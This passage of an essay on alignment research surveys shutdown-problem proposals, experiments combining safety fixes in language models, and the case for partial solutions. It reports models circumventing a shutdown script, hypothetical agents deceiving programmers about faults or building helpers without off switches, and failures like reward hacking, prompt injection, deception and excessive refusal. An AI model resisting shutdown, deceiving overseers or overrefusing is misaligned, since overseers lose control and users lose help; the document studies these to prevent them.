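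4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

This divides the problem by property, because one agent has to meet all five conditions. The obvious design gives the agent its normal reward if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does.

Suppose the task is worth 10 points, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button before the agent finishes. The agent could hide a fault, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or fake one, which raises it to 90%. Either trick takes effort and lowers the value of the task to 9 points.

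| Payoff for shutting down | Expected points if it acts normally | If it hides a fault | If it fakes a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the agent's payoff for being switched off is 0, it deceives the programmers to stay on, and if the payoff is 20, it deceives them to get switched off. In this example, any payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 makes honesty the best choice. The range narrows as the agent loses less by deceiving, and if it loses nothing, only a payoff of exactly 10 removes the incentive to deceive.

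Utility indifference is a way of setting that payoff. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposes compensating the AI if the guard presses the detonator, so that it expects the same utility whether or not the guard does so and gains nothing by interfering.

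In the simple model, this meets every condition except the fourth. Suppose the agent builds a helper, and leaving off the helper's shutdown button saves half a point. If someone presses the agent's own button, the agent shuts down and gets its 10 points while the helper keeps running. The agent therefore expects 10 points if the helper has no button and 9.75 if it has one, so it builds the helper without a button.

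The agent also has no reason to repair a broken button, since it expects the same number of points whether or not the button works. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on the method, lists making the agent want to preserve the button as one of the aims, but indifference alone doesn't achieve this.

Soares and colleagues doubt that a penalty for building unstoppable helpers would solve this problem. They expect an agent with a reason to avoid shutdown to search for something that has the same effect but falls outside the penalty's definition. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Turner makes almost the same comparison to argue against building a grader to resist the AI it grades.

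The fourth condition has remained difficult to meet. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to make many different goals corrigible. Its method meets the other four conditions directly but needs an extension to meet the fourth.

### Having no preference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a different proposal, which starts from two theorems about ordinary agents. An agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome it expects after a press will try to cause one. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The theorems assume, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences and plans ahead.

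Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. The agent prefers some outcomes to others when it runs for the same length of time in both, but it has no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. This lack of preference is different from indifference. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a dollar to the salary, but someone who can't compare two careers will usually still be undecided after the extra dollar.

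Suppose the agent earns 10 points if it runs all day and 5 if someone shuts it down at noon, and loses a point in either case if it hides a fault. Hiding the fault would leave it with 9 points instead of 10 for a full day and 4 instead of 5 for a half day. Because it would do worse for each length of time, it doesn't hide the fault, however much hiding it would raise its chance of running all day. Nobody has to calculate a balancing payoff, and the result would be the same if a full day were worth 1,000 points. If hiding the fault lost it no points, though, the agent would have no reason to choose either way.

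*The Veto Variable* (2026), which analyses human override as a disadvantage to an AI, notes that Thornley's agent does not need to be uncertain about its goals. In the off-switch game, an older approach, an AI accepts shutdown because it isn't sure what people want. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem combines the original's two conditions about influencing the button and leaves out the one about successors, so a solution to it would not automatically solve the original problem.

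Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that solutions of this kind have a high "safety tax", meaning they make the agent worse at its work, and doubts that anyone has shown the tax to be necessary. Thornley assumes that an agent has no intrinsic preference about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. An AI might similarly prefer to keep working but prefer to stop when asked.

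Experiments with language models give this some support. Thorstad discusses a test in which models had to solve a series of maths problems and learned partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the 13 models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown at least 88% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. This suggests much of the resistance came from confusion about which instruction mattered more, although nothing important was at stake in the test.

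### Ranking the conditions

A designer who wants shutdown to take priority can build that into the agent's utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) ranks obeying a shutdown instruction so far above the task that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. The paper also uses incomplete preferences, but to represent people who can't compare two options.

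Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five terms with ordinary numbers. In order of priority, they reward the agent for:

1. asking permission and waiting for an answer
2. keeping the off switch working
3. making only true statements
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

Each term has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that the lower terms can't outweigh the permission term. Suppose the agent can score between −10 and 10 points on the task, and the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1. Waiting for permission earns 100 points and acting without it loses 100, a difference of 200. The most the agent could gain from the terms for truth, caution and the task is 120 + 50 + 20 = 190, so it waits.

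Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy meets every condition except the one about successors, which doesn't apply in that case. The proof allows for human mistakes and for information that only one side has. A corrigible agent can still do harm, so the claim that people benefit needs two more assumptions. One is that the person is vigilant, meaning they switch the agent off whenever its proposed action looks worse than shutdown. The other is that shutdown does no harm on average.

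The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. It requires the safety margins created by the weights to exceed anything the agent might gain later. Because the margins can't be larger than the weights, Nayebi's definitions imply that the requirement holds only if the agent values a point at the next step less than a ninth as much as a point now. An agent that valued the future so little wouldn't be much use for a week's work. The limit on the chance of failure also loosens quickly as the task gets longer. If the agent values each step a tenth as much as the one before, then over ten steps the errors in the learned terms have to be roughly a billion times smaller than the margins for the limit to be informative.

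Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain kind, and gives this as the reason for using separate terms. Yet the agent maximises the weighted sum of those terms, which is a single number. In the impossibility proof, the agent can permanently replace its reward with a larger one, while the games in the positive results include no explicit action of that kind. The protection therefore seems to come more from what the terms measure and from the setting than from keeping the terms separate.

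The old objection to penalties also applies here. The truth term rewards an agent that makes only true statements, but the agent, like a person, could still mislead someone by choosing those statements carefully. Nayebi accepts that the remaining risk depends on how well developers measure each term.

### What the later proposals kept

The later proposals kept the conditions and mostly replaced the construction. Thornley's theorems extend those of Soares and colleagues, but Thornley's agent has no compensating payoff. Nayebi takes all five conditions from the 2015 paper but doesn't use utility indifference to meet them. Much of Nayebi's material comes from other subproblems. The setting is a version of the off-switch game, and the caution term adapts a measure of side effects that Turner and colleagues published in 2020 as a partial solution to a different problem.

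Utility indifference probably helped most by showing what was missing. An agent that doesn't care whether its shutdown button is pressed also doesn't care whether the button works, and Nayebi has a separate term for keeping it working. Nobody could have learned this from the list of conditions alone. *The Veto Variable* still counts designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. It also mentions an approach with no special utility function, in which training rewards deference until corrigibility becomes a stable habit. Developers may soon be able to test how well this works in combination with other safety methods.

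### When a division assumes its own solution

Nayebi's longer-task result includes the condition about successors, but meets it by defining any new agent that the agent creates as inheriting all five terms. An agent with those terms is already supposed to be corrigible, so this assumes what the condition requires. A large part of the original difficulty is making sure that the terms survive copying and that nobody alters them. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, though one can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

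Other assumptions are less harmful. Soares and colleagues assume that programmers can already specify a safe way to shut down, and admit that this is unrealistic. A robot that stops while holding a patient is not safe, and defining a safe stop for every situation would be hard. But a developer who had such a definition would still need an agent that didn't resist using it. The assumption therefore leaves the subproblem intact, and another team could work on defining a safe shutdown.

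The off-switch game is a harder case because, as *Corrigibility Transformation* points out, its result depends on an AI that is already trying to maximise a person's utility and is only unsure what that is. Someone who could build such an AI would have solved much of the alignment problem before adding the switch. Strict outer alignment takes less of the solution for granted, but it assumes what form the solution will take. A perfect scoring function would be worth much less if the eventual method used scores only to shape the AI during training.

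## Combining separately developed safety methods in one model

Nobody can yet test whether a solution to outer alignment would fit with a solution to inner alignment, because neither exists. Researchers do have methods that reduce particular faults in language models, such as lying under pressure or leaking private information. A developer wants one model with none of these faults. But most of these methods change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so each new method changes a model that earlier methods have already changed.

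### Ten failures, fixed one at a time

AI agents developed some of the newest fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures in small open models.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
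| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
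| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that conflicts with what it otherwise treats as true | Gemma-2-2B |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to two days. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, and used the score to decide what to try next. The rules prohibited training on answers from a stronger model.

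The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. Raising a benchmark from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these figures, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This mattered because a method can do well on one test of a failure and poorly on another test of the same failure. When one team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there, but only 2% on a second benchmark, and made a third worse.

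With the full set of benchmarks, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. They also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for six human proposals, but the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

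Chen and colleagues did not combine any of these fixes, although three of them were for the same model. They also did not measure whether fixing one failure made another worse.

They did measure general ability. Scores for general knowledge mostly held up, but all ten models got worse at following checkable instructions such as a word limit, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities", which seems too strong. A method failed the check only if the drop was statistically clear, so a ten-point drop could pass. A developer who applied several fixes in turn and compared each new model only with the previous one might lose ten points every time without failing the check.

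### One search for ten failures

In separate experiments, Chen and colleagues had agents look for a single fix that would reduce ten failures together. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion weights. The new list of failures kept deception, sycophancy and concealed uncertainty, but replaced prompt injection, privacy, power seeking, bias and reward hacking with topics like self-harm and child safety. An automated auditing tool, Petri, held 548 conversations with each new version of a model and rated it on each failure from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst.

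The average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. Of 340 versions of the smaller model, 116 improved on all ten failures, as did 141 of 227 versions of the larger one. Help with harmful tasks got worse in 135 of the 340 smaller-model versions, but rarely by much. A single model can therefore improve on all ten failures at once, at least modestly.

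Reducing the failures conflicted with helpfulness, because a model can easily look better on all ten by refusing more requests. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. The best accepted version of the smaller model closed about 22% of the gap, and the best rejected one closed 48%. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too much. A team that judged versions only by the ten failures would have picked a model that was worse to use.

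These experiments provide little evidence about whether ten separate fixes would combine, because the agents never had any to combine. Avoiding several of the failures also depends on recognising a harmful request, so those failures are probably easier to fix together than, say, prompt injection and social bias.

### Two defences in a row

In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied six defences, two each for safety, privacy and fairness, in pairs to six models with one to eight billion weights. They paired only defences with different aims and tried each pair in both orders, which made 144 combinations across the six models.

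In 57 of these, the second defence worked as intended but undid some of the first one's improvement. Some of the losses were tiny, but 31 were more than a tenth of that improvement. The most consistent losses came from adversarial training, which here teaches a model to stay safe when its input has been altered to confuse it. It weakened an earlier fairness defence in all 12 combinations.

The order in which developers apply the methods could matter a great deal. In the examples below, DPO trains a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, while NPO and RMU make it forget particular facts, here about invented authors. The privacy score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the unwanted text the model can still predict.

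| Model | Order | Harmful answers: at first, after one defence, after both | Privacy risk: at first, after one defence, after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | DPO, then NPO | 57%, 41%, 52% | 0.98, 0.98, 0.05 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | NPO, then DPO | 57%, 81%, 61% | 0.98, 0.03, 0.03 |
| Llama, 1 billion | DPO, then RMU | 65%, 47%, 52% | 0.70, 0.70, 0.07 |
| Llama, 1 billion | RMU, then DPO | 65%, 64%, 56% | 0.70, 0.07, 0.04 |

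Meng and colleagues count a conflict only when the second defence damages the first. By that definition, both models have a conflict when DPO comes first and neither does when it comes second. Yet both models gave harmful answers more often when DPO came second. On Gemma, NPO had already raised the rate of harmful answers to 81%, and DPO lowered it only to 61%, still higher than with no defence. A developer choosing an order should therefore compare the finished models as well as check whether the latest step undid an earlier one.

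The models mostly kept their general knowledge, so broad damage probably doesn't explain the losses. But Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, and some of the smaller conflicts might disappear in a second run.

Other work finds that order matters. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) advises removing unwanted knowledge from a model before compressing the model so that it needs less computing power. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines training that rewards a model for behaving the same way when conditions vary slightly. In models with deliberately induced faults, the training reduced reward hacking but made sycophancy worse, apparently because the models were already consistently sycophantic. The paper recommends fixing sycophancy before consistency training.

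### Merging separately trained models

Developers can avoid choosing an order by training copies of a model separately and merging them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, trained five copies: one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and two for helpfulness combined with one of the others. In the simplest kind of merge, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the copies. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, where higher is better:

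| Version | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | 53.5 | 59.1 |
| Trained for honesty | 59.0 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained for harmlessness | 58.8 | 53.3 | 60.1 |
| Average of the five copies | 59.6 | 57.8 | 66.6 |
| New merging method | 59.6 | 58.2 | 79.6 |
| One model trained on the best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 73.2 |

Training for honesty made the model slightly less harmless, and training for harmlessness made it slightly less honest, but averaging the weights of all five copies produced a model that beat the original on every measure. This is surprising, since averaging the solutions to two problems can produce something that solves neither. For example, 8 is a multiple of 4 and 18 is a multiple of 6, but their average, 13, is a multiple of neither 4 nor 6. One likely reason the merged model did better is that the copies all started from the same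 weights and most weights changed only a little, so it could keep much of what each copy had learned.

The new merging method's harmlessness score makes it look better than it is. The score averages results from a safety benchmark and a benchmark for needless refusals. The safety result fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9, so the whole gain came from the refusal benchmark. On a second model, Mistral-7B, the method raised harmlessness from 76.4 to 82.3 but lowered honesty from 62.2 to 61.5.

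### Why the methods interfere

Security researchers were studying these interactions before most of the language-model experiments. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed machine-learning defences in *SoK* and linked each one to other risks it might accidentally raise or lower. Adversarial training, for instance, can make a model leak more private information and treat groups less fairly. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for testing such effects, notes that the survey identified overfitting and memorisation as key causes. A defence that changes how much a model memorises also changes how well attacks that exploit memorised data work.

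*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) describes two ways a pair of defences can conflict. One is that a defence can remove a signal the other depends on. For example, the owner of an image classifier can watermark it by training it to give a particular wrong label whenever a secret pattern appears, which later helps prove that someone stole a copy. Adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to such patterns, so it tends to erase the watermark. The owner can sometimes avoid this by using a stronger pattern than those the adversarial training protects against.

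The other cause is that a later defence can overwrite an earlier one's changes. Meng and colleagues looked for this inside language models in 11 of their combinations. They identified internal changes that supported the first defence and measured which way the second defence moved them. The second defence pushed against those changes in all eight combinations where the earlier protection weakened, and in the same direction as them in the three where it didn't.

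Adding a penalty for pushing back to the second defence's training removed essentially all of the loss in six tests and kept about 97% or more of the second defence's benefit. This repair is promising, but it requires copies of the model from before and after the first defence was applied, so the second team can't develop its method independently.

Sometimes two behaviours depend on the same parts of a model. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that some components of Llama-3-8B contribute both to false answers and to refusals. When they pushed the model's internal activity strongly away from false answers, its score on a truthfulness test rose from 14% to 26%, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark rose from under 1% to 75%. With a gentler push, the truthfulness score rose to only 16%, and about 2% of harmful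 requests succeeded. They also proposed a way to protect the features involved in refusal during further training, so the two aims may still be compatible despite the overlap.

Training objectives can also conflict. Each training step changes the model's weights to improve a score, and improving two scores may require opposing changes. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures this conflict in a model trained both to perform a user's task and to stay safe. When the user's data contained nothing harmful, the weight changes for the two goals were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.02 on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The conflict grew as the share of harmful examples increased.

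The proposed remedy removes only the part of the task's change that opposes safety. If the task calls for three steps east and one step south, and safety calls for a step north, the algorithm drops the step south and keeps the three steps east. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applies a related idea to several objectives at once and reports better trade-offs in summarisation and safety. The user still has to decide how much each objective matters, because the method finds good compromises but can't guarantee that every objective is fully met.

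### Layers and shared weights

Most of these problems arise because the methods change the same weights. A separate filter that screens requests before they reach the model doesn't change them, so it can't undo the model's training. Suppose the filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the model answers 10% of those it receives. Only 1% of harmful requests are answered if the two fail independently, but as many as 10% are if they fail on the same requests. Mistaken refusals also add up. If the filter and the model each wrongly refuse 2% of harmless requests, together they may refuse nearly 4%.

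Two safety methods can affect each other even when they are used at different stages of development. For example, filtering the training data and changing the training objective both affect the final weights. Duddu and colleagues tested the rule that defences combine well if and only if they belong to different stages. On 30 new combinations of defences for classifiers, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Their own rule, based on whether a later defence removes or overwrites what an earlier one depends on, reached 86%.

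Safety methods applied to the same model can still help each other. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered dangerous material out of a model's training data and then added circuit-breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content. The combination resisted attacks that put examples in the prompt better than filtering alone, and did about as well on the other tests. Circuit-breaking may have helped because filtering can't remove information that an attacker supplies later.

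### From small models to frontier systems

Most experiments that combine separate methods use models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and their results vary even between models of the same family. Applying NPO after DPO undid about 70% of the safety gain on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model it cut harmful answers further, from 27% to 14%. This makes it hard to predict how the same pair would affect a much larger model.

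The closest test on a frontier system used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, look for one set of training examples that would reduce ten failures at once. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

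This is strong evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one on failures that people know how to measure. But Sonnet 5 chose its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so that figure is probably somewhat too high, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. This was also another joint search, and none of these experiments combined separately developed fixes in a frontier model. Since none of the methods has a guarantee like universal composability, developers who combine them still have to test the combination on the model itself.

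## The argument for unjoined solutions, and its objections

A developer who finds that two safety methods clash still knows how to do two useful things separately. Demski's claim was that this knowledge is worth having even if nobody ever joins the methods. Spelled out, the argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. The whole problem is too hard to attack directly.
2. A partial solution proves that it is possible to meet one of the conditions.
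3. It also suggests other ways of meeting that condition.
4. People who try to join partial solutions discover better conditions.
5. Work on partial solutions therefore raises the chance of a joint solution.

Demski didn't mention better conditions in 2021, but they mattered so much in logical induction that the argument would be much weaker without them.

### What would support each step

A long run of failed attempts is some evidence that a problem is too hard to attack directly, but a proof that whole families of methods fail is much better evidence. Complexity theorists have such proofs for the question of whether P equals NP, which asks roughly whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Many have therefore worked on related questions they expected to have to settle first. Alignment researchers have no comparable proofs, and a direct attack may work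 well enough for failures that people can measure. Claude Sonnet 5's search for a single set of training examples reduced ten failures at once, without anyone dividing the problem into parts.

It is easy to check whether a partial solution meets an exact condition. With looser conditions, people can fool themselves into thinking they have succeeded, as a team would if it judged its fix for prompt injection by a single benchmark. Proving that a condition can be met is also informative only if someone doubted it.

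One could show that partial solutions suggest other methods by finding later solutions whose inventors used earlier ones, as Eisenstat did with the Demski prior. Resemblance alone is weaker evidence, since two people can have the same idea independently.

The claim about better conditions needs dated records of someone failing to join two solutions and then changing what they were looking for. Garrabrant's history contains such a case, in which Garrabrant defined inductive coherence only after noticing that the two early solutions didn't fit together. Even in this case, someone might have found a better condition by starting from the old betting arguments instead.

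The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. Almost any work on a problem raises the chance of solving it compared with doing nothing, but a researcher planning the next two years needs to know whether partial solutions raise that chance more than working directly on the whole problem would. And if no solution can meet all the conditions together, work cannot produce one, though the work may show which condition to change.

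### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a direct attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of success. Researchers could instead divide the problem into two parts and have an independent 50% chance of solving each, which gives them a 25% chance of solving both. If solving both leads to a joint solution with probability *q*, dividing the problem succeeds with probability 0.25 × *q*, which is more than 2% when *q* is above 8%. Dividing the problem can therefore be the better choice even if eleven out of twelve pairs of partial solutions do not lead to a joint solution.

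These numbers are only an illustration, and the threshold moves a long way when they change.

| Change to the example | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Researchers solve either both parts or neither, with equal chances | 4% |
| Each partial solution is worth 1% as much as a joint solution | 4% |
| The divided route costs as much as three direct attacks | 24% |
| There are five parts, each with a 50% chance | 64% |

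By-products make a large difference because researchers get them far more often than a joint solution. If each partial solution were worth just over 2% of a joint one, the divided route would be better even if *q* were zero. But direct attacks can have by-products too. If a direct attack yields by-products worth 1% of a joint solution on average, the threshold in the third row goes back up to 8%.

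For the row about costs, the alternative is three direct attacks with independent chances, so at least one succeeds about 5.9% of the time. Assuming independence may overstate their combined chance. If all three would fail for the same reason, the second and third add almost nothing and the threshold stays near 8%.

Researchers on the divided route can also save money by stopping early. If each part costs as much as one direct attack, and so does joining them, researchers who stop as soon as one part fails will spend 1.75 times the cost of a direct attack on average, instead of three times, and the threshold falls to about 14%. But they also lose whatever they would have learned from the other part, which is what Demski thought was worth having.

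Adding parts hurts the divided route unless it makes each part easier. If researchers have a 50% chance of solving each part, they solve all five only about 3% of the time, and with six parts the divided route can't be the better choice. If they have an 80% chance of solving each of five parts, though, the threshold is about 6%.

The hardest number to estimate is *q*. It is 100% for remainders on division by 3 and 5, because any two partial answers can be joined by the Chinese remainder theorem, and zero for Selmer's cubic. For alignment, a researcher could defend almost any value in between.

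### Researchers choose the easy parts

In the model, the two parts are equally hard. In practice, researchers can often tell which part is easier and are tempted to start with it. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* warns against this, using the example of an agenda that needs solutions to three problems, A, B and C. If C turns out to be impossible, the researchers have wasted all the time they spent on A. They may discover this too late, because working on a problem with quick feedback constantly feels like progress.

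Suppose there are only two problems, and researchers have a 90% chance of solving A and a 5% chance of solving C. Their chance of solving both is 4.5%. Solving A would raise it to only 5%, while solving C would raise it to 90%. Researchers who spent a year solving A would feel halfway done, although their chance of solving both would have barely improved.

Nate Soares, who led the 2015 work on shutdown buttons, thinks the field as a whole has this problem. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he complains that almost nobody is working on the technical challenges that seem most central, such as how to aim an AI at anything in particular. He expects this to be harder than deciding where to aim it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a similar complaint about researchers doing loosely related work in the hope that it will somehow prove useful. A commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer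 Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* tried to explain how this looks to Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, by comparing it to people agreeing to work on ageing and then proposing radiotherapy for cancer, which is worth having but doesn't stop ageing.

One reader of *Focus on the Hardest Part First* disagreed with the advice and suggested asking three questions before attacking C:

- Is there reason to think the whole problem can be solved?
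- Could we get most of the value without solving the hardest part?
- Is it cheap to check whether the approaches to A and B will work?

The reader would start with C only if the answers were yes, no and no, and thought that this combination hardly ever occurs.

The reader's example was a company whose app matches parents with childcare providers. The company must balance its marketing between parents and providers (A) and check that providers are licensed (B). It also wants a calendar that is always available and always correct, even when a phone loses its connection (C). Computer scientists have proved that no system can guarantee both when connections fail. A team that started with C would be stuck. But connections seldom fail for long, and a calendar that is occasionally out of date is good enough for a childcare business.

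The post's author replied that the advice is meant for problems where every part is necessary. A company can make some money with a mediocre calendar, but an AI built with a 90% solution to alignment might still be "approximately 0% aligned" and kill everyone. The reader doubted that alignment is so all-or-nothing, and added that A, B and C might not be the only set of solutions that works, so somebody who already has A and B may find a substitute for C.

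Much of this disagreement is about whether partial success counts, which probably depends on the alignment problem. A model that leaks private information half as often as before is clearly better, but one that fakes cooperation half as often may be no safer if a single successful deception is enough to cause the harm.

The objection mainly weakens the premise that a partial solution proves something, since hardly anyone doubted that A was possible. The argument still holds for hard subproblems, and for easy ones that help with C or show whether C is feasible, an exception the post makes. In alignment, the temptation may get stronger as AI agents do more of the research. The agents that worked on the ten failures used a score to choose what to try next, so they could only work on problems that somebody already knew how to measure.

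Sometimes combining the solutions is the hardest part, as it was for the cryptographers who could add encrypted numbers with one scheme and multiply them with another. Anyone who followed the advice in 1999 would have stopped improving either scheme and worked on combining them. The separate schemes still had value, but the example suggests that a third or fourth solution to the same condition is worth much less than the first.

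### A good solution may have different pieces

Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem* advises newcomers to pick one subproblem and contribute something nonobvious about it. The contribution should be precise enough that, if it is wrong, someone else can show that today instead of in 20 years.

A critic replied under the page that some of the most plausible approaches would look more like "solving everything at once". One was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave. Another was the act-based agent, which tries to take the actions its user would approve of. These approaches have pieces too, but, the critic wrote, "the pieces don't line up" with the usual list of subproblems. The comment is unsigned, but the critic was probably Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who discussed one of these approaches under his own name elsewhere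 on Arbital.

The critic imagined a group that worries about robots injuring people, offending them or stealing from them. A visitor says the group needs a better account of logical uncertainty and presents a long agenda meant to solve everything. The group can't understand it and asks the visitor to start with a subproblem, like preventing injuries. The critic admitted the comparison was unfair, but it shows how a reasonable request for a smaller result can rule out a better way of dividing the problem.

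Act-based agents are a good example of what might be excluded. If someone asks such an agent to paint all the cars pink, it treats the request as evidence about which steps the user would approve of. The user would presumably object if the agent flooded the garage with paint, so an agent that predicts approval well would avoid this without a separate theory of side effects. An unsigned defence of the approach on Arbital proposes turning nearly all the listed problems into one learning problem, then seeing which parts are hard. It points out that hand-built solutions have a poor record against learned ones.

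Yudkowsky replied that people might not be able to test this before it mattered. A small system might seem to have learned a concept perfectly only because its test problems were the same kind as its training problems. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel. The reply to the critic under the original page, that the existing technical agenda was never supposed to be a complete solution, was a weaker answer, because an incomplete list can still contain the wrong pieces.

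This objection seriously threatens the premise that a partial solution suggests other ways of meeting its condition, because those other ways are useless if the final system doesn't have to meet that condition. The strength of the objection depends on whether the list contains parts or properties. Whatever theory the visitor's robots run on, they must not injure people, so that condition remains a test of the whole agenda. The final system might not need a padded arm or a penalty for touching people. Logical induction offers the same limited reassurance, since the final algorithm has no part for handling frequencies but still passes the Benford test.

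Some properties may also be unnecessary, including strict inner alignment if Turner is right. *The Plan* partly answers this objection. It treats any one plan as just a possible path and looks for subproblems that block many different plans. Work on these is less likely to be wasted when a plan changes, although a completely new approach could still avoid them all.

### The partial solution may be a trick

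Some partial solutions are counterexamples to the claim that a partial solution suggests other ways of meeting its condition. A program can pass the simplest form of the Benford test because someone wrote 0.301 into its code, and an AI that never says anything gives no help to attackers. Both meet their condition, but neither shows how to meet it in a system that has to do anything else.

A trick can still help people improve the condition, by showing that the condition as written doesn't capture what they wanted. They can then add a requirement that rules the trick out, as the general Benford test and Gentry's limit on the work of decryption both do.

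This is a modest benefit, since people usually find tricks in minutes and need only one to see what is wrong. A trick that takes two years to find, and that its inventor mistakes for an insight, is much worse. Other people may conclude from it that the condition is easy, and then build on the trick or move to another subproblem.

Researchers can sometimes expose a trick by changing the problem slightly. If the sequence used numbers whose first digits followed a different pattern, a program that always answered 0.301 would fail, but one that had learned to estimate frequencies might succeed. But some useful solutions also look like tricks at first, and researchers would discard them if they only kept solutions whose methods carry over. Garrabrant's first algorithm for the Benford test was hacky, and logical induction doesn't use its method, but trying to improve it led Garrabrant towards the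 joint solution.

### The success stories are selected

People mostly hear about divided problems that somebody eventually solved. Few people would write or read a detailed history of two conditions that led nowhere. This objection weakens the evidence for the claims about new methods and better conditions, which comes largely from histories of solved problems, but it doesn't show that any premise is false.

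A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose researchers have tried to divide 50 problems this way, and any one success would make a good story. If dividing a problem works 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 64%. If it works 20% of the time, at least one is practically certain. Learning that there is a good story therefore favours the higher rate by a factor of only about 1.6. A success in a single project chosen at random beforehand would favour it by a factor of ten.

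The stories are better evidence of how separate solutions come to be joined than of how often this happens. Garrabrant's dates and failed intermediate attempts show at least one way that unjoined solutions can lead to a joint one. Selection bias can't explain those steps away, although Garrabrant may remember them as neater than they were.

Selection effects also distort how people judge direct attacks. Arbital remarks that everyone in the field has heard "a dozen terrible Total Solutions", and their failures are easy to remember because their proponents promised so much. Work on a subproblem can produce a respectable paper even if it never contributes to anything. If people compare the failed total solutions they remember with the published partial ones, dividing the problem will look better than it should.

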